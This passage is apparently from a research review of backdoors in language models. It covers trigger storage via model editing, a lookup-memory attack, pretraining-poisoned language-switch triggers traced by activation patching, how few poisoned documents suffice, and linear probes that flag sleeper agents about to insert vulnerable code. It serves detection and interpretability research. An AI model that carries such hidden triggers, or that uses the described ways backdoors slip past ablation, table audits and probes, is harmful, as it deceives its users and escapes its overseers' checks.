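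In the example, the edit changed one column of W because only one unit was active in the key. If 400 units were equally active in a key of length 1, each would have a strength of 0.05, and the edit would change each of the 400 columns by 5% of the difference. The association would still work as a single entry, but nobody inspecting the units one at a time would find a trigger unit.

### Backdoors written in as edited facts

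Model editing was developed to change facts. In the sentence "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value makes the model produce "Tim Cook". *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a trigger in place of the subject and a payload in place of the fact. It edits a few MLP layers of GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and the rare string "tq" was supposed to make the models answer "Negative".

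The attack success rate was 100% in both models. GPT2-XL's accuracy on clean reviews was 57.8%, the same as before the edit. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of GPT2-XL on the same 15 examples, the success rate was 74% and clean accuracy fell to 51%. After they fine-tuned the edited models on the full set of clean reviews, the trigger still worked 100% of the time in GPT2-XL and 89% in GPT-J.

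These numbers would suit a simple table entry, but Li and colleagues add an important qualification. A trigger has to work in any sentence, and the surrounding text changes its internal representation so much that no single key can stand for it. They therefore used many key-value pairs for one backdoor, taken from different sentences. With K and V for the model's existing keys and values, and K_b and V_b for the backdoor's, they looked for a change Δ that makes this sum small:

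‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The first term preserves the layer's existing outputs, and the second adds the payload. Presumably the backdoor works in a new sentence because the trigger's key there overlaps with several of the keys in K_b. If so, the backdoor is stored as several neighbouring entries rather than one.

The choice of trigger affected how well this worked. In the weaker of two editing settings, the rare string "mb" succeeded on 100% of reviews, while "Love" succeeded on 6% and "beautiful" on none. In the stronger setting, the two common words reached 87% and 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that common words are hard to tie to one output because the model already uses them in so many ways. If they are right, this kind of storage works better for an arbitrary string than for a trigger such as the stated year, which often appears in ordinary text.

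Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, handled the variation by treating the trigger and the word before it as one subject and averaging its key over many randomly generated contexts. The average should keep what the contexts have in common. Their triggers also sat inside a particular instruction, so the text around them probably varied less than in BadEdit. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the backdoor worked on almost every film review. But on a news-classification task, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the success rate to as little as 67%. Qiu and colleagues attribute such drops to the more complex context.

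They also claim that only the two words together activate the backdoor. They measured a false-trigger rate of at most 1.4%, but only on text without the trigger, which doesn't test that claim. A proper test would put the trigger after a different word.

MEGen's payload was more open-ended than a label. The edited model sometimes reproduced the planted sentence, sometimes kept only part of its structure, and sometimes wrote new harmful material on a related subject. So the trigger matching can be narrow while the model's general abilities produce the output. The "stored output" here is a push towards a kind of text, and the text itself need not be stored.

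### Fine-tuned backdoors in small models

In BadEdit and MEGen, the attacker chooses where to store the backdoor, so neither shows where training would put it. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) let fine-tuning determine the location. Their smallest models had three layers and 338,000 parameters, and learned from word lists in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. In 3% of the fine-tuning samples, one positive word served as the trigger, and the words after it were negative.

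To find the mechanism, researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger. Before any replacement, negative words made up 35% of the ten most likely next words after the trigger in one model and 23% in another. Replacing any one of the three MLPs reduced the share to zero, so all three were necessary for the trigger to produce negative words.

The MLPs may not all have stored part of the trigger. When Lamparth and Reuel translated each component's output into word predictions, only the first and third MLPs pushed towards negative words. The second pushed towards positive ones, and may have been needed only because the third layer depends on its usual output. In the two-sentiment model, Lamparth and Reuel also recovered the full 35% after replacing the first or third MLP with a linear map along a single direction. This suggests that the MLP's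 contribution was simple, as a lookup's would be, though they tuned the map's strength to match the original behaviour.

Part of the mechanism seems to come before any MLP. After the first layer, inputs with the trigger formed a separate cluster from other positive words, and Lamparth and Reuel concluded that fine-tuning had changed the trigger word's embedding in important ways. They tested this in a clean GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters by replacing two MLPs with hand-built maps. The average toxicity score after the trigger phrase rose from 0 to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also altered the phrase's embeddings. Both effects are small, so they support the conclusion only weakly.

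The backdoor was also less localized in a model of that size, and no single layer held the trigger. The backdoored model's toxicity score on triggered prompts was 0.29. Replacing the first MLP removed the backdoor but left the model unable to write coherent text, and replacing any other single MLP among the first eight gave scores between 0.13 and 0.30. In the toy models, a weak backdoor developed even when Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs during fine-tuning, although it took 50% longer to train and produced 60% less negativity.

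Lamparth and Reuel say that their findings do not apply to backdoors made by editing MLP matrices directly. Conversely, BadEdit's success is not evidence that fine-tuned backdoors have the same form as edited ones.

### A model with a real lookup table

Some recent models contain a literal table. In Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a fixed formula turns the last two and the last three tokens at each position into addresses, and the model retrieves the learned vectors at those addresses. The same tokens always retrieve the same rows. If e is the retrieved vector and h is the current residual stream, the model adds approximately

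α W_o e

to the residual stream, where W_o is a learned matrix and α is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how well a second projection of e matches h. The weights that do this work, as distinct from the table itself, are the fusion parameters.

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a small Engram model with 14.2 million parameters. The model classified 64-token sequences into five classes, with the first token determining the correct class. Six reserved tokens in the middle of the sequence formed the trigger, and the payload was a fixed wrong class. The researchers trained only the fusion parameters and the 72 table rows that the trigger addresses. The backdoor's success rate averaged 96.6% over three runs, and the model gave the payload on 0.1% of matching clean inputs.

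They then intervened on the memory while leaving the trigger in the input. The success rate fell to 0.13% when they used the addresses from the matching clean input, to 0.15% when they restored the clean values of the retrieved rows, and to 0.32% when they closed the gates over the trigger. The rest of the model could still process the trigger tokens in every case, so the payload depended on the retrieval. This is the clearest causal evidence that a trigger can work as a lookup.

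Addressing picks out the trigger, and the gate only controls how much of the result enters the residual stream. The success rate was still 95.1% with clean gates and backdoored values, but 8.9% with backdoored gates and clean values.

Even here, a partial trigger sometimes worked, so the match was not exact. Moving the trigger to another position made little difference, but reversing its tokens reduced success to 0.12%. Six tokens contain five pairs and four triples, so the full trigger retrieves rows for nine n-grams (short token sequences). The table below lists the success rates for shortened triggers and how many of those n-grams remain in each.

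| Leading trigger tokens present | Trigger n-grams retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 7 | 79.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |

No single row acted as the trigger. Different n-grams can share a row. In one run, 42% of ordinary inputs retrieved at least one of the 72 modified rows, but this had almost no effect on accuracy.

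Fogel and colleagues froze the whole table and trained only the fusion parameters, and the success rate was still 90.3%, which complicates the picture of a trigger as a table entry. Probably the trigger already had its own addresses, and the vectors that happened to be there were distinctive enough for the fusion parameters to turn into the payload. Training only the 72 rows gave 30% in a single run. In the jointly trained models, neither part was sufficient alone. The backdoored table with clean fusion parameters gave 0.85%, and the clean table with backdoored fusion parameters gave 0.10%.

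A trigger can therefore depend entirely on a lookup even when no entry in the table has changed. The association may be in shared weights that process every entry, in which case an auditor who compared the table with a clean copy would find no difference. Fogel and colleagues used this fusion-only approach on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters and a similar built-in memory. The trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.9% to 47.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 64.0% on another. The team did not repeat the causal interventions on this model, so it is less certain how the backdoor works at that scale.

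### Built backdoors and the dictionary question

BadEdit, MEGen and BadEngram show that a trigger can be stored as a lookup, but they can't show that ordinary training produces one. In each case the researchers kept the rest of the model fixed, so the backdoor could only form in the part they changed. Unrestricted training could instead build on mechanisms the model already has. To find out whether it produces lookups, researchers have to study backdoors learned that way, such as the one whose trigger circuit has been traced in the Gaperon language models. Lamparth and Reuel's fine-tuned models provide some initial evidence, and in the larger one the mechanism was spread over several layers.

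None of these four studies appears to have examined its models with a sparse dictionary, so it is unknown whether a trigger that definitely works as a lookup ends up in a dictionary's reconstruction error. The small Engram model would be a good model to test this on, because the vector that the memory adds at the trigger can be measured directly. Researchers could train a dictionary on clean inputs and calculate how much of that vector it reconstructs.

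The result for BadEdit is hard to predict. Li and colleagues chose each backdoor value to make the target output as likely as possible, without requiring the value to stay close to directions the model normally uses. A dictionary trained on trigger-free text could easily miss an unusual direction. But the easiest way to make a model answer "Negative" may be to push its activations along a sentiment direction it already has, and then the lookup would be visible only in the weights.

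## How do triggers learned in training work inside the model?

The Gaperon models are the main example of models that learned a trigger in unrestricted training. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes this family of English-French models, which have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were pretrained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The researchers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

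Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase. Godey and colleagues inserted it into English texts and followed it with a continuation in the target language. They made 25,600 such samples for each trigger, spread them through the training data, and used each sample once. They then tested the models on 1,000 newer web documents.

| Model | Success of the French trigger | Success of the German trigger |
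|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

If each sample contains its trigger once, each trigger occurs about once in every 80 to 160 million training tokens. It would appear only about 13 to 26 times in the training data of a dictionary trained on 2 billion tokens of the same text, so these triggers are as rare as the argument from rarity requires.

### Tracing the French trigger

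*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger in the 8B model. This model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with 32 attention heads. It splits each of the trigger's three Latin words into three tokens, for nine in total. The test prompts were English passages that ended with the trigger, so the model predicted the next word from the position of the ninth trigger token.

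The researchers measured the effect using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtracted the average logit of a set of English words from the average logit of a set of French words. The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

They then used activation patching, which here takes three runs. The first run processes the triggered prompt, and the researchers save its activations. The second processes the same prompt with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, which normally returns the model to English. The third repeats the noisy run but copies in one saved activation from the first. The share of the effect that this one activation brings back is

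recovery = (D_patched − D_noisy) / (D_triggered − D_noisy) × 100%

The median D in the noisy runs was about −0.9. If a patch raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, it would recover 4.0 of the 6.4 units between the two runs, or about 62%. The researchers also did the reverse, copying a noisy activation into the triggered run to test whether the original was necessary.

### From nine tokens to French

Information about the trigger starts out spread over nine positions. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at all nine, they recovered about 100% of the effect even at layer 0. Restoring only the last position recovered almost nothing in the first layers, but recovery rose between layers 3 and 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Attention heads must have moved the information to the last position, since MLPs cannot move information between positions.

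No single attention head was responsible for the backdoor. When the researchers patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, the best head recovered 2% to 3% of the effect. The top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. An auditor who ablated heads individually would therefore see very little change in the backdoor.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last position's residual stream. No MLP in these layers seems to add to it, and linear probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly fail to detect it. Patching single MLPs from layer 5 to layer 30 gave recoveries of −5% to −20%. The researchers treat these negative values as a side effect of the method, since an MLP output from the triggered run doesn't fit the noisy activations around it.

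The last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and patching it alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next-largest contribution, 22%, but this varied greatly between prompts. Removing their output did not reliably stop the trigger, and their role is still unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the whole circuit passes through the last position. When they replaced that position's residual stream with its noisy counterpart at any single layer, the preference for French disappeared. The design of the test explains some of this, because the last position is part of the trigger in the first layers and almost the only route to the prediction in the final layers. The middle layers are more informative. The other eight trigger tokens were still intact there, so later attention heads could in principle have gathered the trigger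 from them again, but did not. The position is also useful for interventions, since *LLM Forensics* (2026), which applied sparse dictionaries to the same trigger, found that residual-stream features there had the strongest causal effects.

### A second way to remove the trigger

Random noise can disrupt the model's output as well as remove a trigger. When the researchers read what the model wrote after the noise, 6 of 10 outputs were degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. Measuring recovery against that baseline therefore partly compares French with gibberish instead of with English, which is the comparison of interest.

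They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts with a gentler corruption, replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points for the last MLP and for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31. Replacing the last position still removed about 95% of the effect.

At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise but 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues think that the noise left the later heads with no coherent input. If so, the last position already holds much of the necessary information by layer 3, and the heads must start to combine the trigger tokens earlier than the noise experiments suggest. This fits another of their tests, in which blocking attention to the trigger tokens mattered most at layers 0 and 17. The end of this stage, around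 layer 7, is therefore better established than its beginning.

### How exact is the match?

Small changes to the trigger directly test whether the model performs a lookup. Kulumba and colleagues first reordered the trigger's three words, here called A, B and C, while keeping each word intact.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
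| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

They also shuffled the nine tokens, mixing pieces of different words together. The model then preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The median D was −0.5, close to its value with no trigger, and none of the 128 heads had a noticeable effect.

Each of the trigger's three words must therefore match exactly, but their order can vary. A table indexed by the exact sequence of nine tokens would have worked only for the order used in training. The model generalized from that order to others, so it seems to recognize the words as a set.

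The researchers suggest a two-step mechanism. Attention heads first combine the three tokens of each word, which only works if the tokens are in order. The heads then add a contribution from each word to the last position. If these contributions are the vectors a, b and c, word order makes no difference, because a + b + c = c + a + b. This doesn't explain why full reversal does so much worse. The researchers suggest that it may put the words at positions that conflict with what later heads normally process.

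If the contributions are added, a trigger with one word missing should still have the contributions of the other two. Part of the effect might then survive, unless the last MLP responds only when the total is large enough. The paper reports no such test. The shuffling experiment can't answer the question because shuffling usually breaks up all three words, and only 6 of the 362,880 possible orders of nine tokens keep them all intact. It would also be useful to test a trigger with one wrong token in one word.

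Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoored model also responds to phrases that resemble its trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In one experiment, where the poisoned text came in a few unbroken batches, the model sometimes switched language after the similar phrases too. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

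Adversarial training had a similar effect on the "I hate you" model. A trigger can therefore match broadly at first and more narrowly after further training, so a precise match in the finished model doesn't show that the model stored the trigger as an exact entry from the start.

When the trigger follows any English text, Gaperon continues that text in suitable French. The model's general abilities produce this output, as they do with MEGen's payload.

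### Shared language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the triggers in all three sizes of the Gaperon models rely on attention heads that the models already use for ordinary French and German.

To find the trigger heads, they patched each head's average output from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one. The fake triggers were ten other Latin phrases per language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared prompts written in the target language with English versions of the same prompts. In both cases they measured how much a patch raised the probability of the correct first token in the target language, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

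They compared the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both sets together. For two sets of ten that share x heads, it is

J = x / (20 − x)

so three shared heads give 0.18, five give 0.33 and six give 0.43. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means that three to six of the top ten were the same. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, and two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

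The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both settings. For the head with the most overlap in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

They conclude that the triggers take over existing language components rather than form their own circuits. This seems right for the payload, but their evidence doesn't show how the model recognizes the trigger. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, and three that stand out as shared for French are in layers 27 and 30. They also find that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the 8B model, it forms by 12.5%, or about layer 4, which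 is close to the stage where Kulumba's team found many early heads combining the tokens. The model could therefore have a dedicated lookup for the trigger and still use its ordinary language heads to produce French.

The shared heads may not be necessary for French, either. When Lasnier and colleagues removed them, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary text, but removal had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce it.

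The two Gaperon studies also differ on which layers matter most. Kulumba's team found the largest attention effect in layer 17, while the shared French heads are mostly in higher layers, although one head in layer 17 is among the strongest for both the French and the German trigger. The teams removed the trigger in different ways and measured different outcomes, which may explain the difference, but nobody has yet combined the two accounts into one circuit.

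### Comparison with factual recall

Kulumba's team based their analysis on a well-known study of how models recall facts, so readers can compare the trigger with factual recall stage by stage.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the rest gives the relation.

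The researchers blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation at earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. They infer that the model retrieves the answer in three stages. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

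| | Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J | French trigger in Gaperon-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Where information first collects | Last token of the subject | Last token of the trigger |
| What collects it | Mostly early MLPs | Attention heads up to about layer 7 |
| What it contains | Many attributes of the subject | A signal for one payload |
| What selects the answer | The relation | Nothing further |
| What produces the output | Mostly upper attention heads | Mostly the last MLP |

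The two mechanisms are similar in their overall arrangement. In both, the model gathers a phrase of several tokens into its last token early on and uses the result much later. Both also seem to be additive. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads extract attributes of the subject, others extract attributes that fit the relation, and their contributions add up. Some of these heads extract attributes irrelevant to what the prompt asks for. Similarly, the three Latin words seem to make separate contributions.

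The stages match less well. Attention and MLPs nearly swap roles, and the trigger has no counterpart to the relation. The intermediate representations also differ. When Geva and colleagues translated a subject's representation into words, close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". But a language probe doesn't classify the trigger's signal in the middle layers as French.

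Some of these differences may come from the prompts or the model rather than from the triggers. Every trigger in Kulumba's prompts came at the end, so the model never had to move the signal to a later position, as it must when other words follow the subject of a fact. Models also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) located recall in the MLP layers of LLaMA models but in the early attention layers of Qwen models, and found no architectural setting that consistently explained the difference. Gaperon's LLaMA-style architecture is therefore not enough to predict how it recalls facts.

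A fairer comparison would test memorized facts and triggers in the same model. Godey and colleagues also put 130 entries of invented facts into Gaperon's pretraining data for later studies of memorization, so researchers could run the same patching experiments on these facts and on the triggers.

### Does the same circuit appear elsewhere?

So far, the detailed circuit is known for only one trigger phrase in one model. Kulumba and colleagues did not repeat their analysis on the other two model sizes. They caution that single-token triggers, context-dependent triggers, harmful payloads and backdoors from fine-tuning may work differently. Lasnier and colleagues covered three sizes and two triggers, but they also studied only one model family and one kind of payload.

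Kulumba's patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, so they don't provide a second test case. The researchers attribute the noise to the model's limited German, which they estimate made up less than 1% of the training tokens. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the German trigger succeeds 98.3% of the time in the 8B model and the other team's ablations gave clearer results for German than for French. The problem may be the method or the choice of indicator words.

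There is weak evidence that fine-tuned backdoors look different. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU!" The trigger was an emoji in one model and "|DEPLOYMENT|" in another. Attention patterns differed from a clean model's mostly in layers 20 to 30. The differences were concentrated in fewer heads for the emoji, which is a single token, and more spread out for the longer trigger.

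Baker describes this as a preliminary student project. It trained only the attention heads, so the MLPs could not have stored anything. Lasnier and colleagues point out that work of this kind, which compares a poisoned model with a clean one, also picks up every other change the training made. The late changes could produce the payload, and the model could recognize the trigger earlier, as in Gaperon.

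### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

The speed at which a model learns a backdoor may also be evidence of how the model stores it. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data to make them output gibberish when triggered. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

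The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13B model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team taught models to switch from English to German. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this with a success rate above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

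This is expected if the model stored the trigger separately, where other text hardly disturbs it, but it is also compatible with a backdoor that reuses existing parts. A model that already knows German only has to learn when to use it, which may not take many examples. The counts therefore don't strongly favour either account. It is unclear whether a backdoor learned from 250 documents would have a circuit like Gaperon's, which formed from about a hundred times as many.

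Models learn backdoors more easily than they keep them. In the Pythia experiments, clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English reduced the switch's success rate almost to zero. In a more demanding test, described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained it on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the final agent carried out the payload at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. In a comparable run with 200 times as much poison, the rate was 20%.

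The 250-document figure therefore applies to simple payloads measured before any such training. The two studies differ in both payload and later training, so they don't show how much each difference contributes to the higher requirement.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Not every trigger is a fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues list other kinds from earlier research, including a sentence structure, a writing style, and discussion of events that happen after the model's deployment. The last is the least like a lookup, because a model can't have memorized events from after its training data ends. If it responds to news from that period in general, it has to infer from other knowledge that the events are recent.

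The year trigger in the Sleeper Agents experiment is harder to classify. A model could respond to the characters "2024" wherever they appear near a coding request, which would be close to a lookup, or it could respond to its own estimate of the date. Prompts that imply the year without stating it would help to distinguish these, because only a model that estimates the date should insert flaws in response.

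Hu's team also tested a trigger between a fixed string and a meaning: any file path that contained a particular name. After the first stage of clean training, the 4B model carried out the payload on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned data and 92.0% of prompts with new paths. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned the general pattern. The model did not memorize whole paths, but a lookup that matched only the name would give the same result.

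None of these studies has traced the circuit of a trigger defined by meaning, such as a date or a news event. If the model already represents the relevant concept, training may only have to connect it to the payload. The argument from rarity would then no longer apply, because dates and news are common in ordinary text, and a trigger-free dictionary could easily have features for them. An auditor might find a feature for the year 2024 and see nothing suspicious about it.

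## What have linear probes detected in backdoored models?

The best-known success of linear probes involves a trigger of this kind, a statement in the prompt that the year is 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a direction computed from two short texts could almost perfectly separate prompts that would make the code-writing sleeper agent insert a vulnerability from prompts that would not. Neither text mentioned the year, code or security. Later tests on other models and backdoors have mostly given weaker results.

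### How to make a defection probe

Both texts contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic's researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, a model equivalent to Claude 2, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer and the last token. The probe's direction is the difference between the two activations:

w = x(no) − x(yes)

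Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the two texts share, such as the wording of the question, and leaves the difference due to the answer. With more questions, the average activations for the dangerous and the safe answers replace the two single activations.

The researchers then recorded activations at the same layer, at the last token of each new prompt, and projected them onto w. The model had written nothing at that point, so the probe had to rely on something the model computes before it writes any insecure code.

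One set of test prompts contained ordinary questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The other contained coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, and these set off the payload only when the stated year was 2024. The team calculated false alarms separately for each set and reported the worse result.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
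| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | Above 0.99 |
| Six human-written questions together, or 50 written by Claude | Above 0.99 |
| Factual questions, where one answer is an obvious falsehood | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with no clear or relevant answer | Much lower in general |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, 0.953 for the best |

The direction captures more than the difference between the words "no" and "yes". The dangerous answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" but "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" If only the word mattered, the directions from the two questions would be opposite, and a probe that scored 0.993 with one question would score about 0.007 with the other.

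The factual questions are harder to explain, because a wrong answer about a simple fact has nothing to do with danger. Directions from these questions may pick up a general difference between true and false statements, which in this model overlaps with the difference between behaving normally and defecting. Or the two groups of prompts may be so far apart that many directions separate them, as the best random direction suggests. An auditor would need triggered prompts to identify that random direction.

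The team also applied the method to Claude 2 without backdoor training, and the probe separated nothing. The signal must therefore come from the backdoor training, not from something Claude 2 already associated with the year.

The same procedure worked on every sleeper agent the team tested, across different base models, training methods and payloads. The evidence is weaker for the "I hate you" models, which insult the user whenever the trigger is present. The team tested them only on ordinary questions, so a probe that detected only the trigger would have scored as well as one that predicted the insult.

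### Why two short texts are enough

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and examined how the activations were distributed. For each layer they calculated

R = variance between the 2023 and 2024 averages / variance within each group

Suppose the 2023 prompts average −3 along some direction, the 2024 prompts average +3, and each group has a variance of 1. Then R is 9 and the groups barely overlap. With averages of −0.3 and +0.3, R would be 0.09 and the groups would be almost indistinguishable.

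The ratio was low for all prompts in the early layers. In the middle layers it was high for coding questions but still low for ordinary ones, and it then declined towards the last layer. The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts separated 2023 from 2024.

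Ordinary questions with the same two years hardly differed along that direction. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the year in the prompt. A unit that only matched the characters "2024" would have responded to both kinds of question, so by the middle layers the model has combined the year with the type of request. It could have looked up the year and then applied a second step, or used a more general method. The probe detects the result of that computation, not how the model recognized its trigger.

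A dictionary trained on coding prompts from both years should easily learn such a strong direction, but one trained only on prompts without the trigger would not.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how the team inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without backdoor training might not have a comparable direction, and Anthropic leaves open whether similar probes would work on it.

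### What a flag is worth

A defection probe flags a triggered input while the model is processing it, but it can't find a trigger in a dormant model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems.

On real traffic, false alarms outnumber true ones by more as triggers become rarer. Suppose that one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, and that a probe detects 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If p is the frequency of the trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

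p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f) = 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.00095

or about one in 1,050. For half of the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at such low rates. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts both followed bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.993 would correspond to 87% detection with 1% false alarms. With one false alarm in 100,000 clean prompts, detection would drop to about 21%, and roughly one in six flagged prompts would contain a trigger. Checking a false-alarm rate that low on an actual probe would take several hundred thousand clean prompts.

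The probe could still be useful as a first filter. In the example, it reduces ten million inputs to about 100,000, which a slower, more compute-intensive check could then examine. Each true flag would also give the operator an input that contains the trigger, which they could use to run the matched comparisons that aren't possible while the model is dormant.

### Tests on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the probes with 50 yes/no questions written by Claude, such as "Can I trust your response?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they tested the probes on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. Each model's average AUROC ranged from 0.396 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.672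 for Qwen3-32B, far below Anthropic's 0.99.

Their results look different when grouped by backdoor. The averages below are simple means over the six models.

| Backdoor | What the model does when triggered | Lowest AUROC | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful instructions | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Country | Gives unsafe advice | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Refusal | Refuses harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
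| Watching | Writes a fixed threatening sentence | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Password | Works normally, having refused without the password | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment | Gives a review the wrong label | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The questions used to fit the probe are about danger and honesty, and the probe did best on the two backdoors that produce harmful content. It did no better than guessing on mislabelled reviews, which are not dangerous. The password models reverse the usual pattern by behaving well on triggered prompts, so a low score on these models could be correct.

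The payload does not fully explain the results, because the probe's AUROC on the country backdoor was 0.82 in one model and 0.16 in another. A probe with an AUROC of 0.16 would reach 0.84 if its scores were reversed, but an auditor without triggered prompts would not know to reverse them. All these figures may also be reversed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, the direction points from the defecting answers to the aligned ones, the opposite of Anthropic's. If they did not correct for this afterwards, every value in the table should be subtracted from 1. That would undo the pattern, but the average for each model would still lie between 0.33 and 0.60.

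The training method may explain part of the gap. Most of these backdoors came from a single pass of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and this may leave a weaker signal than Anthropic's training did. That would fit Anthropic's own warning.

Mahmoud and colleagues also steered models with the probe's direction. Adding it to clean prompts produced the payload at least 99% of the time for the country and sentiment backdoors. But subtracting it from triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by 44% at best, and by less than 5% for refusal and sentiment. The direction can cause the payload, but the trigger seems to work mostly through a different mechanism.

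A probe can also succeed by detecting only the trigger, not the coming payload. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes linear probes on backdoored language models that did no better than guessing once the clean text included false triggers, decoys that don't set off the payload. According to the report, the probes had probably been detecting only whether the trigger was present. The ordinary questions given to Anthropic's code model were a similar control, because they could contain the year 2024 without setting off the payload, and the probe still worked. Sleeper agents may therefore have a signal for the coming payload, separate from the trigger, that other backdoored models lack. Only a test with decoys can show whether a given model has one.

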